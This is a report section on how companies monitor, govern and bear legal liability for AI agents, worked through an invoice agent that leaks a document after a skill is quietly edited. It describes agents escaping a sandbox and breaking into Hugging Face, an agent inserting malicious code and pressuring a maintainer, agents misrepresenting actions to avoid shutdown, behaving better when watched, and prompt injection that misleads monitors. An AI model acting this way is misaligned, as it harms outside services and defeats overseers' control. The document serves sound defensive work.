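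## Where can an agent's actions be observed and stopped from outside it?

A valid chain of permissions can still carry a false bill or a leaked document, so a company also needs to see what its agent does and be able to interrupt it. A monitoring point is a place in the chain of systems where someone can record or stop an agent's actions. There are up to eight between the clerk's request and the money leaving the company's bank:

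| Monitoring point | What it sees | What it misses | Can it stop an action in time? | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's interface | The text sent to the model and each tool request it produces | What tools really did; everything, if the company runs the model itself | Yes, until the host receives the tool request | Model provider |
| Host | The user's request, loaded skills, tool calls and results | Work inside remote tool servers | Yes, before each call it carries out | Deployer or host developer |
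| Gateway | Tool names, inputs and the calling program | The user's request; calls that take another route | Yes, call by call | Deployer or gateway supplier |
| Sandbox or operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The purpose of an action; events on other companies' machines | Yes, for local actions | Deployer or cloud provider |
| Identity provider | Logins, tokens issued, their scopes | What someone does with a token | Only the next action, after revocation takes effect | Deployer or identity company |
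| Network exit | Destination, time and amount of data | The content of encrypted traffic | Yes, for unapproved destinations | Deployer or network company |
| Outside service's log | The action as the service carried it out, and the token | The request and text behind it | Yes, if the service checks before acting | Service operator |
| Payment network | Payer, payee, amount | The invoice, the e-mail and the agent's instructions | Yes, before it approves the payment | Bank or card company |

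The model provider can withhold a response that would start a harmful tool call, but it can't take back one that the host has already received. If the model has been downloaded, the provider depends on others for any information about its use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, cites a finding that model developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it.

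The host records only the agents that run in it. A participant in a NIST workshop complained of not knowing which AI systems staff use, including on personal devices. If a clerk pastes invoices into a private agent account at home, the company's host does not record it.

A gateway can block one call and let the rest of the task continue, but it works only if agents cannot bypass it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends routing all necessary network access through a monitored gateway and, where possible, allowing only listed destinations. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

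A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and connections an agent can use. It can catch a skill's script opening a file of saved passwords, which may never appear at the gateway as a tool call. Sandboxes can fail, as in a July 2026 case described in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. Agents built on OpenAI models got onto the internet during a security test that should have kept them offline, then broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find answers to problems they couldn't solve. The federal guidance tells organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit faulty settings.

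The identity provider can cut an agent off from many services at once, though it can't see how anyone uses the tokens it issues. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. They wanted containment to follow the agent's permissions instead.

A list of approved destinations at the network exit could have stopped the fake Postgres server from sending details of users' computers to an outside address. It would have done little against postmark-mcp, because that tool's blind copies travelled through the e-mail service along with the genuine messages, so the destination looked familiar. The list also can't block traffic between the integration firm's server and the accounting service, because that traffic doesn't pass through the company's network.

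The outside service has the last chance to refuse most actions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

The payment network is involved only when the company pays a bill, so a bank would not see the agent leak a document. The bank might notice a new payee, but a 4,900-euro payment to a paper supplier looks ordinary, and the bank may not be able to recover the money.

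### An attachment goes to a stranger

Suppose the paper supplier phones on Wednesday because a stranger has a copy of its latest invoice. The finance team asks its mail service for a list of sent messages and works backwards from there:

| Record | What the team finds | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | On Monday at 10:07:42, the invoice went to an unknown address, using token 7Q | The destination and the token |
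| Identity provider | The invoice agent received token 7Q at 10:01 under the finance manager's grant, which covers reading and sending mail | Whose authority the agent used |
| Gateway | At 10:07:41 it allowed a call to send_email from session 118 | The tool and the session |
| Host | In session 118 the clerk asked for last week's invoices to go into the accounts; the host then loaded the invoice skill and recorded a fingerprint of its text | The user's request and the skill |
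| Marketplace | The fingerprint matches a version from Saturday, which added a line about sending copies to an "archive" address | Where the instruction came from |

The clerk asked only for bookkeeping, but the permissions the manager had granted happened to include sending mail, and the new line in the skill led the agent to send it. If the host had kept only the skill's name, the team would probably have read the current version, from which the author might already have removed the line.

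The host's log includes the request, the skill and the stranger's address, but the same leak could have had causes that this log would not show. If a malicious mail tool had added a hidden recipient, the host and the gateway would both show a normal message to the supplier, and only the mail service would show the second address. If a thief had used a copy of the token from another computer, the mail service would show the message, but the host and gateway would show nothing at 10:07. The team can rely on the absence of entries only if it knows that both were recording at the time.

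The gateway allowed the call one second before the message left, so no person had time to stop the leak. An automatic rule at the host, gateway or mail service could have held any attachment addressed to a recipient the company had never written to. By Wednesday, the team can revoke the token and remove the skill, but it can't get the invoice back.

### Asking the agent what it did

The finance team could also ask the agent whether it sent the invoice to anyone. The model would generate an answer from whatever text the host gave it. That answer may be a guess if Monday's conversation is gone. If the conversation is still there, the skill is too, and it might tell the agent not to mention the archive copies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that an agent may also misrepresent its actions to avoid constraint or shutdown.

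A mail service logs each message when it sends it, and the model's later output doesn't change that entry. The log is therefore better evidence of what happened than the model's own account, though not of why it happened. A faulty or dishonest service can keep a false log, so matching records from two separate companies are more convincing than either record alone.

Ordinary code also writes the host's log, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit it. The six agencies therefore recommend isolating agents so they cannot write to logs. Under the federal practices, organisations should enforce the same separation and keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped records, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They should also keep the tool calls that a control rejected, because these can show what an agent was trying to do.

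One way to protect a log is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that accepts additions but no changes. That system can chain the entries together. If eₙ is the newest entry and H is a function that turns data into a short fingerprint, it stores

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing Monday's entry would alter every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole system could recalculate them all, so the company should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere. The chain can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

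Some companies use an AI model to read logs and flag suspicious actions. An instruction hidden in an invoice may mislead that model as well as the agent, because both read text the attacker wrote. The National Law Review reports that the federal practices warn of exploits aimed at monitors and recommend attacking the monitors in tests. They also recommend canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task needs. The finance team could place a fake password file on the agent's machine and set an alarm to go off whenever anything opens it.

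### One trace across several companies

The investigation was easy because every record in the example had a matching token or session number. In practice, the mail service may have no record of session 118, and the two systems' clocks may differ by more than a second. On a busy morning, the team might therefore find a dozen messages that could match one call.

The monitoring standard OpenTelemetry addresses this with traces. A trace groups all the steps of one task under a shared identifier. Each step is a span, with a start time, an end time and a link to the step that caused it. Part of Monday's trace might look like this:

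```
invoke_agent invoice-agent            10:00:03 to 10:09:20
    chat (model requests send_email)  10:07:36 to 10:07:40
    execute_tool send_email           10:07:41 to 10:07:42
        tool server sends message     10:07:41 to 10:07:42
```

The links give the order of events even if the clocks disagree. This is useful with several agents because, according to a paper cited by Rao and colleagues, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant.

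Products also need to use the same names for the same operations if their traces are to be combined. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* defines shared names for model calls, agent operations and MCP. For example, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses one span for each call in which a model answers or requests a tool.

These conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field for the AI system's name with one for the provider, version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 required the tool's name in the label of each tool span. The conventions all still had "Development" status in May 2026. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, reports that they have since moved to their own repository and remain in development. It recommends using them but tracking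 versions. If the finance team's alarm searches for an old field name, it could keep running after an update but find nothing.

A shared format also doesn't ensure that anyone fills in the fields. The integration firm's server writes its own spans, so a dishonest firm can leave out a recipient. An outside service may ignore the trace identifier. A list of calls may not explain a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a fuller record called decision–action lineage, which runs from the source data through the decision to the effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents. In the invoice case, that record would link the outgoing message to the line in the skill that prompted it.

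### Is identity a missing layer?

The federal practices recommend monitoring at four layers, which The National Law Review gives as model, harness (the application that runs the model), host (the machine that application runs on) and network. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving identity off this list. Parnes is an executive at the security company Mitiga, which has an interest in the subject, but the Drift theft supports the criticism. The companies that lost Salesforce data didn't run Drift's model, application, machines or network, so they could only watch what the Drift connection did in their own Salesforce accounts.

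Elsewhere, the guidance does address identity, calling for minimal access and for revoking credentials that an agent has used in an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that it also refers to a federal report on protecting identity tokens. An article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity security company, and summarised by Lebanon24 calls identity the strongest part of the guidance, though the guidance rarely uses the word. The article argues that an investigator first needs to know whose credentials were used, because nobody can establish an agent's intent during an incident.

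The guidance covers how to limit and revoke credentials, but its list of layers to monitor leaves out how agents use them. This omission matters more to a finance team whose agent works in other companies' services than to the guidance's main audience, laboratories testing agents on their own systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors do tell operators to log and regularly audit changes in identity and privileges.

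The finance team would first need a list of the agent's credentials. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue an AI system's keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident. The BeyondTrust article suggests judging a company's readiness by how quickly it can find every credential an agent can use and separate what the user did from what the agent did in the user's name.

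But monitoring credentials wouldn't have caught the changed skill, because the token was valid and covered sending mail. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop said that identity monitoring, like network and machine monitoring, may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. They also wanted records of the agent's reasoning. Such records would help explain the leaked invoice, but they are text generated by the model, so they need to be checked against the mail service's log.

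The OpenID Foundation told NIST in March 2026 that people already expect more detailed information from identity systems than those systems can provide. For example, a mail service that receives only the permission "may send mail" has no way to check whether a message is part of the agent's bookkeeping task for Monday.

### How many harmful calls do monitors catch?

Companies choosing between these monitoring points have little public evidence on how often each one stops a harmful tool call. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Their report organises what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how well any monitor works.

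Several difficulties help explain the lack of measurements. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how far behaviour should depart from normal before someone acts, and what to do after an alarm. The correct answers needed to test a monitor are often late, expensive or unavailable. The finance team, for example, only learned that Monday's message was harmful because the supplier phoned. Rao and colleagues also cite concerns that a model may behave better when it detects monitoring, which would make a monitor look better in tests than in use.

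A useful test would send known harmful and harmless calls past each monitoring point, then count the harmful calls stopped before they took effect and the harmless ones stopped by mistake. The coding benchmark V3AST-Bench does part of this, but its programs check for harm only after the agent has acted, in a test where the researchers have every record.

In the British test mentioned above, investigators found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review cautions against treating this as a failure rate for commercial agents, because the testers had switched off some safeguards. It can't be used as a detection rate either, because nobody knows how many actions the investigators missed. Real incidents suggest detection can be slow. The thief who took METR's key used it for three weeks, and the Drift intruder exported data for at least ten days.

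False alarms are a problem too, because agents act so often. Lebanon24 reports that BeyondTrust's research found coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, or about 45,700 a day. They did so in response to some 132,000 user requests, nearly ten commands for each. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless command in a thousand, reviewers would get about 46 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take almost four hours. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, the checks would take about 38 hours, a full working day for about five people.

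Narrow rules still suit a finance agent better than checking every call, even though it makes fewer calls than a fleet of coding agents. For example, a rule that holds attachments sent to new recipients would apply to few messages and wouldn't require judging the agent's intent. A monitor could also assess every call and send only its highest-confidence warnings to a person.

### Privacy, delay and split records

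A record detailed enough to explain the leak would contain the supplier's bank details and the text of every e-mail the agent read, including private messages from staff. It would also show when the clerk worked and how quickly. Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify its user. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the federal practices on keeping evidence with their privacy and data minimisation duties before an incident.

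The finance team could keep tool names, recipients and file fingerprints for a year but delete the full text after two months. A fingerprint is enough to confirm which invoice left the company without storing another copy. Keeping the full text for two months would have covered the METR theft. If the team discovered a leak after deleting the text, it would still know where the data went but might be unable to tell whether a changed skill or a hidden line in an e-mail caused the leak.

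Delay depends mostly on whether a person has to approve the call. Ten automatic checks at a third of a second each add about three seconds to the task, while ten approvals by a manager at two minutes each add twenty minutes, and the clerk might as well enter the invoices by hand. Rao and colleagues cite a related concern that people can't keep up with live monitoring at scale. The six agencies suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so that a person can investigate while the restrictions are in place.

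Encryption hides the content of messages from the network exit. If a company installs its own certificate on its machines, the exit can impersonate the remote service, decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. But this exposes employees' passwords and private browsing to whoever runs the exit, and some programs reject the substitute certificate. For approved agents, the host and gateway can already read each call, so recording it there is less intrusive. The network exit is more useful for finding unapproved agents, because it can show connections to AI services from unexpected machines.

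The hardest records to get are those that belong to other companies. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other suppliers may control the technical evidence, and that buying through an intermediary can limit access to it. Workshop participants called for contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also block sharing. The integration firm could reduce this conflict between privacy and access by handing over only the entries that carry the finance team's trace identifier.

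*Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's published account of the May meeting, reports that the agency plans to revisit its guidance on log management and is considering separate work on tracing AI systems. MeriTalk notes that these plans have no deadlines. In the meantime, slow access to records can cause disruption. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that can't establish how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than necessary. If the mail service takes until Friday to provide its log, the finance team must decide on Wednesday whether to shut down every agent that can send e-mail or risk another leak.

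## How do organisations govern the agents and connections they run?

A company usually starts governing its agents by listing them and their connections. With such a list, the finance team could shut down fewer agents that Wednesday, because it would already know which ones could send e-mail. After making the list, the company names an owner for each agent, approves its components, limits its access and decides which actions need a person's approval. It reviews these choices as things change, and eventually retires the agent.

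### One agent, from approval to retirement

The finance team's entry for its invoice agent might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Enter supplier invoices from e-mail into the accounts |
| Owner | The finance manager, with the head of IT as deputy |
| Components | A saved copy of the invoice skill, with its fingerprint; the integration firm's tool server |
| Access | Read the invoice mailbox; create bills in one ledger |
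| Needs a person's approval | New suppliers; bills above 5,000 euros |
| Never allowed | Sending mail; changing bank details |
| Next review | In six months, or when the model, the skill or the server changes |
| How to stop it | Disable it in the host; revoke its tokens at the mail and accounting services |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity. Each identity should belong to a user, a department or a supervising agent. A small company probably does best to assign each identity to a named person, because someone has to decide how to respond when, for example, a supplier calls about something the agent did.

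Approving the skill means reading one version and keeping a copy of it. The bookkeeper's Saturday edit would then have had no effect until somebody approved it. But a saved copy also misses the author's corrections, so someone has to look for new versions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want components to be up to date as well as approved. The company can't save a copy of the integration firm's server, but it can ask for a contract term requiring notice of changes to the server, and regularly compare the server's tool list with the one it approved.

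The entry forbids sending mail because the agent never needed to, and a token without that permission would have prevented Monday's leak.

IMDA advises companies to define what triggers a review, such as a new model, a modified tool, worse performance or a change in the law. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full one for a new model. This ranking works badly for skills. The line about "archive" copies caused the leak, but it would have looked like a small change of wording. The finance team should fully review any change that affects where data or money goes, however short it is.

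To retire the agent, the team has to uninstall it and revoke its tokens at every service. The six agencies recommend periodically comparing the list with the agents that are running, which should reveal any retired agents that were not shut down. Someone must also know how to enter invoices by hand. IMDA warns that staff can lose this knowledge when agents take over a process, leaving the company unable to do the work if an agent fails.

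### Five kinds of risk

The six agencies' guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, came out in May 2026. It sorts the risks of agents into five kinds:

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Example for the finance team |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone takes over its identity | The agent can send mail when it only needs to read it |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the system up badly | The system checks the agent's permissions at start-up and never again |
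| Behaviour | The agent does something nobody intended, or an attacker steers it | Told to clear a backlog, it books every unclear invoice as office supplies |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a supplier number and another pays against it |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which step or party caused the result | Three agents each hold part of the record of a false bill |

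A real failure often combines several of these. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to its customer support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker takes over the component. The agent relies on stored permission decisions, so it can call account functions that should need a fresh check each time. Because the company hasn't separated its agents, the attacker also reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds.

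The agencies recommend checking that each third-party component comes from a trusted source and recording it in a trusted registry. Agents should use only tools and versions on an approved list, which the company regularly re-checks. People should be able to read the logs of tool use, and tool descriptions should follow a standard format without persuasive language.

The source check would have been enough to catch postmark-mcp, since Postmark had never published its server on npm. The agencies also point buyers to guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. A company that has these lists can quickly find which of its tools contain a malicious package. These lists help less with skills, because they don't cover written instructions. The agencies don't measure how much any of these steps reduces risk.

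### Only for low-risk tasks?

The agencies tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out the invoice agent, which reads bank details and records debts, as well as many agents that companies already run. The agencies themselves note at the start of the guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

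Other parts of the guidance are less strict. They recommend increasing an agent's access in phases and requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and the conclusion advises starting with low-risk tasks. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the advice as a starting point. That reading fits the document better, because the guidance would not need rules for high-impact actions if agents never took them.

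TechInformed cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that up to 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. IMDA's case studies include an agent that runs a monthly payroll, one that drafts reports on where a private bank's customers got their wealth, and one that helps shortlist job applicants. None of these tasks is low-risk, so the companies limit what the agent can do. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, the payroll agent works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details, which stay in a protected area of the hardware. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a maximum for the total transfer.

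Sorting by action is therefore more useful than sorting by task. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, scored each type of request to its own IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. On the same principle, the invoice agent could save drafts freely and post bills under set conditions, while the finance manager would still handle bank details.

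The agencies also suggest that companies consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process before they give it to an agent. If the paper supplier could send invoices as structured data, ordinary accounting software could import them. No model would then read the supplier's e-mails, so an instruction hidden in one would have no effect.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

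IMDA's framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Much of it matches the six agencies' advice, including minimal access, lists of trusted tool servers and gradual roll-outs. But the agencies set low-risk tasks as the default, while IMDA asks each company to weigh risks against benefits and decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. IMDA is stricter about particular products, and advises against using OpenClaw as supplied in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

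In January, IMDA told companies to audit whether human oversight still worked, but not what to measure. The May revision, version 1.5, suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds may not be reading what they approve. The revision also adds the use of outside suppliers' agents as a risk factor, because the company may see little of how they work.

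MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, deals with that problem by confining each supplier's agent to that supplier's products by default. It does this because suppliers have tested their agents within their own products but perhaps not across other companies' systems.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is introducing coding agents in stages. In October 2025 it introduced two, for its own staff only, on lower-risk systems and without any MCP servers. Meanwhile it built central logging and a controlled route to approved servers. It is now opening that route, starting with the server for the design tool Figma, and extending the agents to other agencies and then to contractors. These cases show that the framework's advice is workable. However, the companies and agencies are describing their own systems, and they give no figures for incidents before and after they adopted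 these controls.

### MoonPay's 200 tool servers

MoonPay, a payments company that converts between ordinary money and digital assets, had approved its staff's AI tools but had no reliable list of the tool servers connected to them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, which MoonPay wrote with its supplier Speakeasy in September 2026, describes how this happened. The security team started with browser controls, but staff then used MCP to connect their assistants directly to e-mail, calendars and messaging systems, and the controls couldn't detect those connections. After approving a connector for one purpose, the company often lost track of what else agents did with it.

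MoonPay tested Speakeasy's control system for 30 days against criteria it had written in advance, then introduced it across the company. Connections now pass through a gateway tied to the company's login system, with permissions for each server, tool and team. The system blocks unapproved servers by default and looks for personal data, card details, hidden instructions and destructive commands. Companies can run these checks in a log-only mode to learn what normal use looks like before they block anything.

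The system now covers more than 200 tool servers, over 60,000 agent sessions and more than 5,000 connections. These figures show how many connections a company can accumulate, but MoonPay had no reliable earlier count to compare them with, so they don't show how many it still misses. The account doesn't report how many harmful calls the system stopped or how many legitimate ones it blocked. It says that most employees barely noticed the change, but both authors have reason to present the project as a success, and Speakeasy is a member of the foundation that published the account.

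### How many companies have unknown agents?

Like MoonPay, many organisations may lack a list. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a survey commissioned by Token Security. According to TechInformed, 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems, and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the previous 12 months.

Token Security sells identity controls, so it benefits when companies worry about unknown agents. TechInformed doesn't report how many people responded or what they were asked. If there were 100 respondents, chance alone could move the 82% by seven or eight points in either direction. The wording of the questions could matter more, because an "unknown agent" could mean anything from a browser assistant that someone tried once to a program with access to the payroll, and an "incident" anything from a wrongly booked meeting to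 a stolen database. The problem seems widespread, but we can't tell from these figures how serious it is.

Evidence from people with nothing to sell is more limited. The complaint at NIST's workshop about unknown AI systems describes the same problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Neither survey figure shows whether companies could stop an agent after finding it. Managers' answers to that question would be weak evidence, because those who have never tried to shut down an agent can only guess. The six agencies advise organisations to test their procedures for containing a compromised agent. For example, the finance team could disable the invoice agent at a quiet time and measure how long the mail and accounting services keep accepting its tokens.

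### Do approval queues push staff elsewhere?

A common objection to these controls is that they slow people down until they find a way around them. A company can make staff wait before they install a component and again before each action an agent takes.

The evidence on installation is mostly anecdotal. GovTech found its route to approved servers too cumbersome and dropped a requirement for complex set-ups on each developer's machine. At MoonPay, untracked connections spread through tools that the company had already approved, so a slow approval queue isn't the only cause of such connections. Neither account measures whether longer queues lead more staff to use unapproved tools, though that seems likely. A ban with no quick alternative could send the clerk to a private account that the company can't monitor. MSD reduces the wait by giving agents with little independence a lighter review.

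The evidence on approvals for single actions is better, because software records what people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

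These users stay in an approved tool but turn off its protection. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward doing this. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes another customer whose engineers hated the prompts, but skipping them was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One engineer there had built a prototype that sent only sensitive actions to a person.

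Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, varies approval in a similar way. It reads files without asking, and approval to edit files lasts for one session. It explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. If a command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again even when the user has approved that type of command before.

### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they can be critical when there is more to consider. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates doesn't directly measure how well they spot danger.

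Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Each worked on a coding task, and at some point a prompt showed them a clearly dangerous command to approve or refuse. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, which judges each tool call, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

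People stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful than employees would be, because they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the automated check and doesn't report how many harmless commands it blocked in this experiment. Still, the artificial setting alone can't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since the testers were in that setting from the start. The drop suggests approval fatigue, which NIST warned about.

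Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, none of the 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded with the check on. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Claude with permission checks bypassed, so the automated check had very little to stop.

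Since August, the check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The published tests cover coding, where dangerous commands often delete or expose something. A false bill for 4,900 euros does neither and looks like the agent's normal work, so the tests don't measure how well such a check would protect a ledger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

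An automated check can be compatible with the six agencies' guidance, which suggests using another agent to validate tasks against company policy. But the agencies insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve an action. The finance team could have the check screen routine calls and keep its own short list of calls that the manager must approve.

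The manager is more likely to stay alert if the list is short. If the agent handles 60 invoices and only three come from new suppliers or exceed 5,000 euros, the manager can open all three. IMDA recommends brief approval requests that make the risk clear, and suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. For a new supplier, the request could show the bank details beside those on the signed contract.

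To find out whether the manager reads the requests, the team needs more than IMDA's measure of how often reviewers reject an action. A low rejection rate could mean that the manager isn't paying attention or that the agent makes few mistakes. The team could occasionally add fake invoices with wrong bank details to a test ledger that can't pay anyone, and count how many the manager catches. If the manager approves most of them, the team should shorten the list further or have the accounting service block such invoices automatically.

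## What does the law require of each party, and who is liable?

If the manager approves a forged invoice and the company pays it, the law determines who bears the loss. Little of that law mentions AI agents, and the EU's AI Act has no separate category for them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

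The Act divides most duties between providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use one at work. For the invoice agent, the host's developer is normally the provider and the finance team's company is the deployer. The model's developer has separate duties. The bookkeeper, the integration firm and the marketplace have neither role if they only supply or list a part. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, the Act can apply when a system's output is used in the EU, so companies outside Europe may also have to comply.

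An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives these dates:

| Applies from | Rules | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models |
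| 2 August 2026 | Telling people they are dealing with AI; marking synthetic content; disclosing deepfakes | Providers; deployers for deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Providers and deployers |

Invoice processing is not on the Act's high-risk list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches nine kinds of agent with the laws they trigger. For an agent that reads invoices and triggers payments, it lists data protection law, and adds the high-risk rules only if the agent also assesses creditworthiness. The Act's strictest duties will therefore not apply to the finance team's agent, even in 2028, unless its job changes.

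### Model developers

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give companies that build on them enough information to understand their limits. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and secure the model. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it falls into this category. The duties still cover only the model, not each skill a user adds.

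The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

In the United States, binding rules for model developers come mostly from the states. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The federal practices on containing agents and NIST's identity tenets are voluntary.

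California is also using older law. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes one claim under the state's unfair competition law and another for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions, drawn from OpenAI's own reports, on which the company lost control of agents in testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks.

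OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled yet. If the nuisance claim succeeds, a developer could be liable for harm to outside services it has no contract with. The case is less likely to settle who is liable when a customer's agent causes harm, because OpenAI was running these agents itself.

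### Host developers

As the provider of an AI system, the host's developer must make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The clerk already knows, but a supplier who receives an e-mail from the agent about a missing invoice may not, so that e-mail needs a notice. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that these duties also cover organisations that put their own brand on a system, even if they bought the model elsewhere.

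The developer of a general-purpose host can't know whether customers will use it for invoices or job applications. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the developer either exclude high-risk uses in both the contract and the software, or design for the most strictly regulated use it can foresee. Developers probably can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that draft Commission guidelines would treat linked agents as high-risk if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

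Under the recitals of the EU's Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also makes the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. National authorities supervise most other hosts. Anthropic's Claude Code and an independent host that runs Claude could therefore have different regulators for the same fault.

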